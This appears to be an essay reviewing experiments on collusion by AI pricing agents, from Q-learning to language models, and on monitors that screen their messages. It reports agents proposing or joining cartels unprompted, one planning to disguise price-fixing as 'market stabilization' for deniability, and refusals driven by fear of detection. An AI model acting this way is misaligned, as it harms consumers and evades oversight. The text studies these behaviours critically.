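In several of these experiments, agents may have taken the channel itself as a hint to collude. An agent given a private line to its competitors and a goal of maximising profit might reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants it to use that line. Agrawal and colleagues didn't suggest collusion in their instructions, but they expected capable models to interpret the channel as an implicit nudge. The channel reached only other sellers, so it had few obvious legitimate uses.

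This objection is weaker for the Arena, where agents already have to negotiate with suppliers to run the business, and emailing a competitor is one option among many. A real purchasing or sales agent would probably have email for the same reason. GPT-5.5 never accepted a cartel proposal, so having a communication channel and a profit goal doesn't make collusion inevitable.

The instructions left out much of what a careful deployer would include. Agents in the 2025 auction test were told that risk checks were someone else's responsibility, and the test's report leaves an explicit instruction to obey competition law for future work. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered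 proposing it later in the same run. A direct prohibition from the deployer might work better than the model's own knowledge of the law, but these experiments didn't test one.

Many of the agents also knew or suspected that they were in a simulation, which could have made them more or less likely to collude. An agent might collude more readily if it believes no real customer will pay the higher price. Opus 4.8 used the simulation's rules to justify a cartel in one case, but in another it refused because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thought Opus 4.8's refusals came from fear of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. An agent that refuses mainly from fear might behave worse in a real market where it expects nobody to check.

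According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established whether models can tell a benchmark from real operations as reliably as people tell a video game from real life. Days before Andon Labs published the July results, Anthropic had found less deceptive behaviour in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. The two evaluations used different methods and don't necessarily contradict each other, but a good score on a general safety assessment evidently doesn't rule out collusion in a competitive market.

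It seems that many current models can form cartels in plain language and that some will do so without being asked. The reported frequencies are much less informative, because a figure such as 9 in 12 depends on the instructions, the other agents, the number of rounds and how the model interprets its situation. None of these experiments included a human manager who could notice and stop the scheme, a limitation that Agrawal and colleagues mention for their own auction.

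### Reading the messages

Explicit collusion leaves unusually good evidence, since a message proposing a minimum price of $2.15 needs little interpretation. An overseer must still obtain the messages, which may be held by firms that profit from the cartel, and find the relevant ones among ordinary business correspondence.

People could not read everything that large numbers of agents write, so another model would probably screen the messages first. Even an accurate model would produce many false alarms if cartels are rare. Suppose a marketplace handles a million messages a day, 100 of them from a cartel, and a model catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,100 messages, of which only 95 would come from a cartel. Judging whole conversations instead of single messages would help, as would checking whether prices moved after an apparent agreement.

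How accurate such judges are is mostly unknown. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 500 rounds ten times each and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948, where 1 means complete agreement. This shows that the model scores consistently, but it could be consistently wrong, and the researchers didn't compare its scores with those of human readers. The model also scored the sellers' reasoning instead of their messages, so even correct scores wouldn't show how well it could detect a cartel from the messages alone.

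The auction test gives more direct evidence of how a judge can go wrong. In some games, o3 gave high scores to sellers who negotiated with a buyer, even though sellers could not message each other. It gave Claude Opus 4 a 9 for agreeing to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they traded at 52. Arranging this privately may break the rules of a sealed-bid auction, but buyers and sellers also agree on prices in ordinary sales. o3 also gave DeepSeek V3 a 9 for a deal with a buyer that would "clear below rival sellers' price floors", which sounds more like competition than a cartel.

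Similar arrangements between a buyer and a seller contributed to high scores in games where sellers could talk to each other, so the range of 19% to 75% probably overstates how often sellers formed cartels. The judge, o3, was also one of the models judged, with a score of 51%. In one game, it quoted the same sentence as evidence against both Qwen 3 and Grok 3 Beta. Both may have sent the sentence, or the judge may have confused the two participants, which would be a serious error in an investigation of rival firms. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* reports no human check of the scores.

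Competitors can also have legitimate reasons to write to each other, such as when one supplies the other. In the July Arena round, Opus 5 moved into wholesale and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, according to TechFeed. Most of the text in such an email would look like a normal supply offer, and a judge would have to recognise that one condition changes its purpose. Fable 5 considered describing a price-fixing agreement as "market stabilization" to give itself "plausible deniability". Its private reasoning was much more explicit than this wording, so an overseer who read the reasoning could have spotted the plan more easily than one who saw only the email.

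An agent that proposes a cartel in plain language reveals it to every agent it invites, including those that refuse. The Arena has a tool for reporting other agents' unfair behaviour, and Opus 4.8 hesitated before joining its cartel because the cartel could be reported. An agent like GPT-5.5, which turned down every proposal it received, would have the proposal in its inbox as evidence.

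## Tacit collusion: agents that respond to each other's prices

Two pricing agents that cannot send messages can still respond to each other's last prices. Older experiments on this used Q-learning agents, which start with no knowledge of the market and learn by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Newer experiments use language models, which have general knowledge from their training text and reach high prices within 300 rounds.

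### How Q-learning chooses a price

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face, called a state, and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then choosing the price with the highest estimate in every later round. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous round. The algorithms choose among 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, so each table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells.

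After each round, the algorithm updates the one cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here s is the state, a is the price the algorithm chose, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the state that followed. The discount factor δ is 0.95. The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment, so the new estimate is weighted 85% on the old one and 15% on what the algorithm has just observed.

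A rival's reactions enter the table through the last term. Suppose that both firms charged 1.93 in the last round and that the algorithm's estimate for cutting its price to 1.66 is 6.00. It tries the cut and earns 0.414, compared with about 0.337 for staying at 1.93. But the rival has usually answered such cuts with low prices, so the best estimate in the new state is only 5.50. The updated estimate for the cut is

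$$0.85 \times 6.00 + 0.15 \times (0.414 + 0.95 \times 5.50) \approx 5.95$$

The algorithm's estimate for cutting is now slightly lower, although the cut raised profit immediately. If this happens often enough, that estimate falls below the one for staying at 1.93, and the algorithm stops cutting. The algorithm only has a record of what tends to follow each price and does not model its rival's intentions.

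An algorithm that always chose the price with the highest estimate would never find out about the others. In round t, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms therefore choose a price at random with probability

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

In the main experiment, β is 0.000004. The algorithms still choose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2% after a million. They visit each cell about 20 times through random choice alone.

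### What the algorithms learned

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They ended a session when neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds, which happened in nearly all sessions. Sessions typically took between 400,000 and several million rounds, depending on how quickly exploration faded. The average was 850,000 rounds in the middle of the range of settings.

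The average profit gain was 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.70 and 0.90 across the other learning rates and exploration speeds. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Random changes in demand lowered it only to 0.80, but it dropped below 0.60 when a second firm entered and left the market at random.

Real firms can usually choose from more than 15 prices, and it's unclear how much this matters. With 100 prices, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 0.70. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), which fixed training at two million rounds, found that the number of prices mattered much more. The average price was 64% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price with 15 prices, but only 24% with 100.

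High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn how profitable undercutting is. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that make punishment possible or worthwhile. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a price cut, priced almost competitively. So did algorithms that gave little weight to the future. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was 0.16, and about 0.12 of that could come from the list of permitted prices, which doesn't include the exact competitive price. (The profit gain rose slightly again at still lower discount factors, which the theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues think this is because the discount factor also changes how fast the algorithms learn.)

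Once the algorithms had settled on their prices, they also forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, choosing the cut that would earn it the most in that round. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, still above the competitive price. Prices then rose gradually, and in most cases this punishment ended after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of sessions, the algorithm that cut its price first lost more from the rival's response than it gained from the cut.

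After small price cuts, both algorithms dropped their prices below the level of the original cut. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be strange if prices were just drifting back to their earlier level, but makes sense as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern but dispute this interpretation, partly because a forced price increase sets off the same response.

The two algorithms seem to develop the path back to high prices together. In 92% of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from every one of the 225 states, even after both firms had moved away from it. But the responses differed from session to session, and Calvano and colleagues found no common pattern even among pairs that had settled on the same prices. This partly answers the coordination problem that the folk theorem leaves open, because each pair eventually settles on a high price through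 random experiments and their consequences, without having to work out which one to aim for.

### Is Q-learning too slow and too easy to exploit?

At one price change an hour, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years, and at one every five minutes, about eight. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that profits begin to rise well before learning is complete. Firms could also train their algorithms in a simulation before using them in a real market.

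Simulated training only helps if what an algorithm learns with one partner is useful with another. To test this, Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners and let them keep learning without random exploration. The profit gain first fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Even this faster relearning would take tens of thousands of rounds at real prices.

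Part of the slowness is specific to Q-learning, which updates one cell at a time and treats 1.66 and 1.70 as unrelated options, although learning about one price is informative about the other. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests more advanced algorithms that use such similarities. In the same market, these algorithms reached collusive prices much faster, with each playing a best response to the other, but only in some runs. Faster learning therefore makes tacit collusion more plausible in practice, but not reliable.

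The second objection is that a smarter competitor could exploit a Q-learning algorithm. Calvano and colleagues think there is little room for this after training, because the algorithms' usual choices earn only about 0.2% less profit than the best available response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best long-run plan against each trained algorithm and found that it would raise profit by 17.5% on average. They suggest that the 0.2% figure covers only a single price change, whereas their plan can keep deviating. For five pairs that they trained with a procedure closer to the original, the average gain was still 10.4%. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a literature review, reports a test in which a neural-network algorithm exploited a Q-learning algorithm instead of colluding with it.

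There may not be many firms to exploit in this way. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, and it cites work in which enough continued exploration eliminated the collusion. The Q-learning experiments seem to prove that software can reach high prices without messages or instructions to collude, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in real markets.

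### Language models in the same market

Language models don't have to start with a table of arbitrary estimates. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into the test market for 300 rounds and showed them data from the previous 100 rounds. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was also a machine.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the agent that its top priority was to maximise the user's long-run profit and encouraged it to explore different pricing strategies. One version, here called the profit prompt, repeated that profit was the main goal and told the agent not to take actions that would undermine it. The other, the sales prompt, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that charging less than its competitor usually means selling more.

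Both versions led to supracompetitive prices and profits over the last 50 rounds. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.689 and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The extra information in the sales prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference, because agents with the profit prompt consistently said yes when the researchers asked them whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more.

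A deployer could easily write either version without thinking about collusion. Asking the model beforehand might not help. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and the answer was no.

The results held up when demand varied at random and when one firm had the better product. Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by telling them in the sales prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before, but the agents were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars in their plans.

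This is only weak evidence against strategic behaviour. Impatience should make collusion harder, but the instruction doesn't specify how much better early profit is. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers profit sooner, and the grim trigger needs a discount factor of only 0.39 to hold the monopoly price. A better test would be to instruct agents that next round's profit is worth only a fifth as much as this round's.

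GPT-4 was an old model by the March 2026 version of the paper, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, again with 21 runs but only with the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 (median 1.72), and the average profit was 27.19 per 100 potential customers (median 29.19). This is an average profit gain of 0.43 (median 0.60).

GPT-5.2 therefore still priced above the competitive level, but its average profit was well short of the near-monopoly profits that GPT-4 had earned with the same prompt. The agents also can't have coordinated their prices well in every run, because two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would have had a profit gain of 0.89, about twice the actual average. In at least some runs, the agents must have charged quite different prices or gone far above the monopoly price. The repetition shows that a newer model still prices this way, but it doesn't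 show that newer models collude better.

### Avoiding price wars

Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans from the 42 original runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. They converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checked whether it was closer to statements about avoiding a price war or starting one. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the statements about avoiding one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

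The sentences make up only 0.3% of the plans, and an agent's written reasons may have little to do with its choices. The researchers therefore tested whether such a sentence changes prices. They chose three sentences that agents had written. In one, the agent advised against drastic price cuts because of "the risk of an unhealthy price war". The researchers then went back to an early round of a completed run, replaced the agent's plan with one of these sentences, erased its other notes and let it set a price again. They did this with each sentence, for both agents, in rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 observations.

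On average, the agents charged 0.039 more than in the original runs. Fish and colleagues describe this as approximately 5% of the monopoly markup (the monopoly price minus cost), but the markup is 0.925, so the increase is closer to 4%. Prices rose by 0.058 in runs with the sales prompt and by 0.020 in those with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues suggest that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, so the planted sentence raised their prices less.

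Erasing an agent's notes could also change its prices, whatever the new plan contains. A second test makes this explanation less likely. The researchers repeated the procedure with four sentences in favour of undercutting the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038. Both tests erased the notes, so the difference between their results must come from the sentences.

The test provides strong evidence that the agents' written plans affect their prices, but weaker evidence that the agents fear retaliation. A plan that advises against drastic price cuts is close to an instruction to keep the price up, and an agent could follow it without considering what its rival would do. The effect is also small compared with the gap of 0.452 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Because the test covers only the first few rounds, it provides little evidence about what keeps prices high later.

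### Do the agents punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues used a regression to estimate how an agent's price from round 101 onwards depended on its own price and its rival's price in the previous round. The regression allowed for differences in the average price between runs.

| Prompt used by both agents | Effect of own last price | Effect of rival's last price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
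| Sales prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |

With the profit prompt, an agent's price is about 0.010 lower after its rival cuts its price by 0.10, and about 0.010 higher after an equal increase. This response roughly halves with each following round. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a reward-punishment scheme that fades over several rounds. With the sales prompt, which produced lower profits, the response is much weaker and only marginally statistically significant.

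Responses of this size would not deter a price cut. Suppose a firm cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.662 for one round and then returns to 1.925. It would immediately gain 0.074 in profit. According to the estimates for the profit prompt, the rival would lower its price by 0.027 in the next round, then by 0.013, then by 0.006. These responses would cost the first firm about 0.026 in total, roughly a third of what it gained. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the rival's price fell by about 0.24 from 1.78, which made nearly all price cuts unprofitable.

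The agents might react more sharply to a large, sudden cut than the regression suggests, because the regression averages over all the price changes in ordinary play. Forcing a price cut on one LLM agent would show whether they do. The expectation of a price war may also matter more than the actual response. An agent that expects harsh retaliation won't cut its price, so it never learns that the retaliation would have been mild. That could keep prices high for a long time, but a competitor that tried undercutting would soon discover that it is profitable.

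### Dividing a market without messages

Competitors can also collude by dividing the market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied agents acting for two firms, which chose how much of products A and B to make. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total quantity. In the main setting, the first firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while the second had the opposite costs. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that the game would last 50 rounds.

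If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, as a monopolist, it produces 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800 per round.

Either firm could still raise its profit to 2,000 for one round by making 20 units of the other's product. The threat of returning to competition deters this if the firms' discount factor is at least 0.36, close to the 0.39 in the test market. The temptation to deviate is therefore about as strong as with a high price, but market division is easier to coordinate because stopping production of a product is a much clearer signal than raising its price by a few percent, and the target of zero is obvious to both firms.

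Lin and colleagues tested six models, pairing each agent with another running on the same model. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the two products completely between them. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 27% lower than under competition. Many models divided the market, but only a few restricted production enough to harm consumers.

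Some specialisation is expected even between competing firms, because each has reason to concentrate on the product it makes more cheaply. Lin and colleagues reduced this incentive by narrowing the costs to 49 and 50. At those costs, competing firms would split both products almost evenly, but the GPT-4.1 agents still divided the market. The cost difference is therefore unlikely to explain the division in that run.

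The instructions may have contributed, however. They told the agents that making very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if it was more profitable. This hint could lead one agent to stop making a product, and its rival could then expand because it no longer faced competition, even if neither agent expected retaliation.

Lin and colleagues think the agents understood the threat, because they never returned to a market they had left even though returning would have been profitable in the short run. But an agent that never considered going back would also have stayed out. The agents' notes are mixed evidence. A GPT-4.1 agent planned to watch for "sudden retaliation" from its competitor, while a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent thought that returning to a product it had left looked profitable.

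### Strategy or textbook advice?

Language models are trained on a lot of business writing, much of which warns against price wars. An LLM agent might keep its price high because this is standard advice, without working out how its particular rival would respond. Fish and colleagues do not settle what in the training data makes the models avoid price wars. They add that court cases and research on algorithmic collusion, including their own paper, could enter the training data and strengthen the tendency.

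Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, so the monopoly price ranged from 1.92 to 19.2 and the agents can't just have remembered it. This doesn't rule out a general preference for stable prices, which would carry over to any of these markets.

Lin and colleagues chose a market in which firms choose quantities of two products, partly because such markets rarely appear in public texts. This makes it less likely that the models were copying a known solution. But the idea of specialising in what one does best is at least as familiar as the advice to avoid price wars, so the experiment only partly answers the objection.

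The planted sentences don't show whether an agent calculates the consequences of its prices or follows a rule of thumb either, because a reminder about price wars would raise prices in both cases. A better test would change the market so that the two kinds of agent behave differently, for example by having them play against a competitor that visibly never responds to price cuts. An agent that calculates the consequences should start undercutting this competitor, while one that follows a rule of thumb might keep its price high. Calvano and colleagues' tests with no memory and little patience served a similar purpose for Q-learning, and prices fell in those tests.

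The experiments with language models clearly answer the objection about Q-learning's speed. The agents reached high prices within 300 rounds, which is less than a year of daily pricing or two weeks of hourly pricing, and their deployers didn't have to train them first. The objection about exploitation is unresolved. Fish and colleagues argue that language models are less vulnerable because they perform well in many environments, but an agent that avoids price wars on principle would be an easy target for a rival that doesn't.

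The remedy may depend on why the agents keep prices high. If they are following general advice, a deployer might lower prices by changing a sentence in the instructions, as the sales prompt partly did. If they are responding to a real threat of retaliation, a firm that changed only its own agent's instructions could end up in the price war the agent had been trying to avoid.

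## Whether tacit collusion survives between unlike agents

Most experiments on tacit collusion pair an agent with a copy of itself. Rival firms choose their agents separately, so the agents may differ in model, instructions, patience and data. The argument that such differences break collusion goes like this:

- Agents of rival firms usually differ in ways that affect how they set prices.
- To keep prices high without messages, each agent has to care enough about later rounds, notice when a rival cuts its price, and settle on much the same price as the rival.
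- A difference between the agents removes at least one of these conditions.
- When a condition is missing, prices fall to the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents built on an openly available DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They ran each combination ten times in the test market. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

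| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% |
| Both patient, one without the rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

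### Unequal patience

The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents a discount factor of 0. The theory behind the experiment predicts that collusion lasts only if each firm's discount factor reaches a threshold, which is 0.39 for the monopoly price in the test market. The two discount factors need not be similar. For example, agents with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95 are both patient enough.

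The results fit that reading. The mixed pair's price of 1.62 is close to 1.64, the midpoint between the prices of two patient agents and two myopic ones, so replacing one patient agent with a myopic one removes about half of the price increase. If the difference between the agents itself weakened collusion, the mixed pair's price should have been well below the midpoint.

Price leadership could explain why some increase remains even though a myopic agent has no reason to hold a high price. If a firm knows that its rival will always choose the most profitable reply to its last price, it does best in the test market by holding its price at about 1.65. The rival then charges about 1.55. The first firm earns 0.237 and the rival 0.300, compared with 0.223 each under competition, and neither has to punish the other. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent's price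 averaged 1.653 and the myopic agent's 1.602.

### Unequal data

The theory's other prediction is that collusion takes more patience when a rival might miss a price cut. With the test market's profits, the condition for holding the monopoly price becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{0.074}{0.074 + 0.115\rho}$$

Here 0.074 is the one-time gain from a cut, 0.115 is the profit lost in each later round of competition, and ρ is the probability that the rival detects the cut. The threshold is 0.39 when ρ is 1, 0.56 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.87 when ρ is 0.1.

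At a discount factor of 0.95, a 4% chance of detection would be enough to deter a price cut. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices should have detected cuts at least that often, because it could still see its own sales. If both firms charge 1.925 and one cuts to 1.662, the other's share of customers drops from 36% to 22%. But in the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent with less data settled on 1.60 and stayed there. Its rival first tried a higher price, got no response, and later moved to 1.55 to take some of that agent's customers. The price fell because the agent with less data didn't use the information it had, a case the theory doesn't cover.

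Keppo and colleagues didn't test two agents that both lacked the other's prices, so their experiment can't separate the effect of unequal data from that of missing data. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran a similar market and found that hiding rivals' prices from both agents roughly halved the price increase, although single runs varied widely. Missing data can therefore lower prices even when both agents lack it.

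Keppo and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Differences between the agents again lowered prices, but from a much higher starting point. Two patient agents averaged 2.31, a patient and a myopic agent 2.00, and two patient agents with unequal data 2.09, all above the monopoly price of 1.925. If both firms charged 2.31, their profit gain would be only 0.14, because so many customers would leave. It would be 0.96 at 2.00 and 0.83 at 2.09. The differences therefore probably brought the firms closer to what a cartel would choose.

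### A different algorithm or a smaller model

The lowest reported price among the unlike pairs was for the language model and the Q-learner that had stopped learning. Keppo and colleagues had first trained each Q-learner against another Q-learner. None of the 20 mixed runs settled within 1,000 rounds. The language model tried to hold its price steady but eventually followed the Q-learner down as the Q-learner kept jumping between prices. For runs that didn't settle, the reported figure is the lowest price in the final round, so 2% and 8% somewhat understate the average price.

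Keppo and colleagues conclude that the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's signals, but the partner's unfamiliarity alone may explain the result. Calvano and colleagues' trained Q-learners also did much worse at first with new partners of their own type. They needed tens of thousands of rounds to recover, so a run of 1,000 rounds gives a Q-learner little time to adapt to any partner.

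Keppo and colleagues also cite field evidence from German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues found that margins rose when both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that collusion needs similar agents. But the study compared one adopter with two, so it doesn't show that the two adopters had to use the same software.

Model size made almost no difference to the final price. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version from the same family, prices settled at 1.78 instead of 1.80, although this took 458 rounds instead of 195. In the run they describe, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds and the smaller one 83 times. The smaller model could follow the larger one's steadier price, and by about round 249 it had settled between 1.80 and 1.85.

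Keppo and colleagues call this a leader-follower pattern. It solves the problem of choosing a common price, because only one agent has to choose and the other can copy. The larger model then moved to 1.75, just below its follower's 1.80. At those prices, the leader earns about 15% more than the follower.

### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient agents, all running on the same model. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. All three percentages are relative to the competitive price for two sellers, even though that price falls as sellers are added. The table below uses the competitive price for each number of sellers. Its last column gives the discount factor at which a grim trigger can hold the monopoly price.

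| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price reached | Above the competitive price | Discount factor needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.62 |

Five sellers still charged about 15% more than the competitive price, so their market was not close to competitive. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, while two got only 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This contradicts the idea that each extra seller makes collusion harder. Three sellers charged more than two partly because the monopoly price rises when more products are on sale, as fewer customers choose to buy nothing, but they also coordinated better.

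The agents may have settled on the monopoly price partly because, with three sellers, it is 2.00, a round number that several agents could easily choose independently. Multiplying all prices and costs by a number that makes the monopoly price no longer round would show whether this matters.

The drop with four and five sellers was probably due to difficulty finding a common price. Three sellers took 208 rounds on average to settle, four took 542, and five never settled. The test for settling also gets stricter as sellers are added, since five sellers form ten pairs and every pair has to stay within 5%. Lack of patience can't explain the drop, because every agent's discount factor was 0.95.

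### Models from four providers

Apart from the Q-learners, the agents in these experiments were still closely related. *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, using each provider's cheapest version with reasoning set to the minimum. Four firms competed for 200 rounds in each of eleven kinds of market, and each kind was run 20 times. In the mixed markets, either two models ran two firms each or each of the four models ran one.

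| Models in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Profit gain of each model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | Claude 0.95, Gemini 0.88 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | DeepSeek 0.87, Gemini 0.59 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | Gemini 0.52, GPT 0.17 |
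| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | DeepSeek 0.39, Claude 0.27 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | Claude 0.25, GPT −0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | DeepSeek 0.26, GPT −0.48 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | Claude 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09, GPT −0.29 |

The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised the profit gain from 0.24 to 0.73, while Claude and DeepSeek together had a lower profit gain than the average of their separate markets. With all four models in the market, the price was close to competitive, at 6% above the benchmark of 1.33.

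These effects of mixing are suggestive at best. None of the seven is statistically significant in the paper's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, though the result for all four models narrowly passes a second test.

Gemini's influence comes from the first few rounds. It always opened at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and then came down. After round 30, both Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing their prices, so the market stayed about where it was. GPT kept changing its prices, and only 11 of the 100 runs that included it settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it.

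The high prices don't seem to depend on punishment. When newly undercut by a rival after round 30, Gemini lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time. A rival that priced slightly lower could therefore usually keep the extra profit.

### Who raises prices and who profits

DeepSeek did that in its market with Gemini, where it charged 1.79 on average and Gemini charged 1.85. Gemini was the reason prices were high, but DeepSeek earned more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds the same ranking by earnings in all the two-model markets, with DeepSeek first, then Claude, Gemini and GPT. The paper says the ranking also holds in the market with all four models, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there.

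Fish and colleagues found something similar when they gave one GPT-4 agent the profit prompt and another the sales prompt. Both still charged supracompetitive prices. The agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than the other, but it charged less than it had against a copy of itself. In their test with unequal products, however, the firm with the better product charged more and earned more.

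Bichler and colleagues studied a more competitive market, in which the cheapest seller wins every customer and competitive prices are at most about 0.13. They built two different agents on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The first read the full price history each round and named a single price. The second read a summary and wrote a set of probabilities, which a program used to draw its price. In the last 100 rounds, the first agent always charged 0.36, the highest price allowed. The second charged the same price two thirds of the time, undercut it by one small step in the other rounds, and took 66% of the profit.

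This was a single run, as were all of the study's mixed markets of language models, and other combinations ended differently. When three sellers included both designs, prices ended close to the competitive level. When all the sellers were of the first design, prices stayed high, with three sellers averaging 0.26 and four charging 0.36.

An opponent that keeps undercutting can still bring the price down. Bichler and colleagues paired the first type of agent with a learning algorithm that used the rival's prices to work out what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm priced one or two steps below the agent and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent gave up its high price and both prices fell to about 0.19. An agent that avoids price wars can therefore be exploited, at least for a while, and how long it keeps its price high affects how long customers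 overpay.

Differences between models may protect customers less than they appear to, because firms choose their models and those looking for profit have no reason to choose combinations that break collusion. Suppose two of the four sellers use Gemini. According to the table above, the other two would earn most with Claude, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 with DeepSeek and 0.72 with Gemini. If two sellers use Claude, the others would earn most with Gemini. Neither pair would therefore earn more by switching together from the mixture of Gemini and Claude, which is also the most profitable of the eleven markets. However, these differences in profit are small compared with the variation between runs, and a firm that switched alone might do better with another model.

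### When rivals rent the same model

Rival firms' agents may not differ much, because a few companies provide most of the leading models. Their instructions could match too. Fish and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share ready-made chatbots, including some for pricing. Competing sellers that picked the same chatbot would be using the same model with the same instructions.

Two agents can behave alike without responding to each other. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each model set an opening price 220 times, before seeing any rival's price. Gemini always chose 3.00 and Claude always chose 2.50. If several independent firms used the same provider's model, an outsider would see them all charging the same very high price, but the only cause would be the model's own tendency.

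A shared tendency makes it easier for agents to find a common price, a step that the folk theorem doesn't explain. That price isn't necessarily profitable. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini, all the firms stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. A shared tendency also doesn't stop a firm from undercutting the others. If the agents kept their prices whatever a rival did, one firm could switch to a different model and take the others' customers.

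Prices alone may not reveal whether agents are responding to each other or just following the same habit. A forced price cut would show the difference, because agents that share only a habit would not react.

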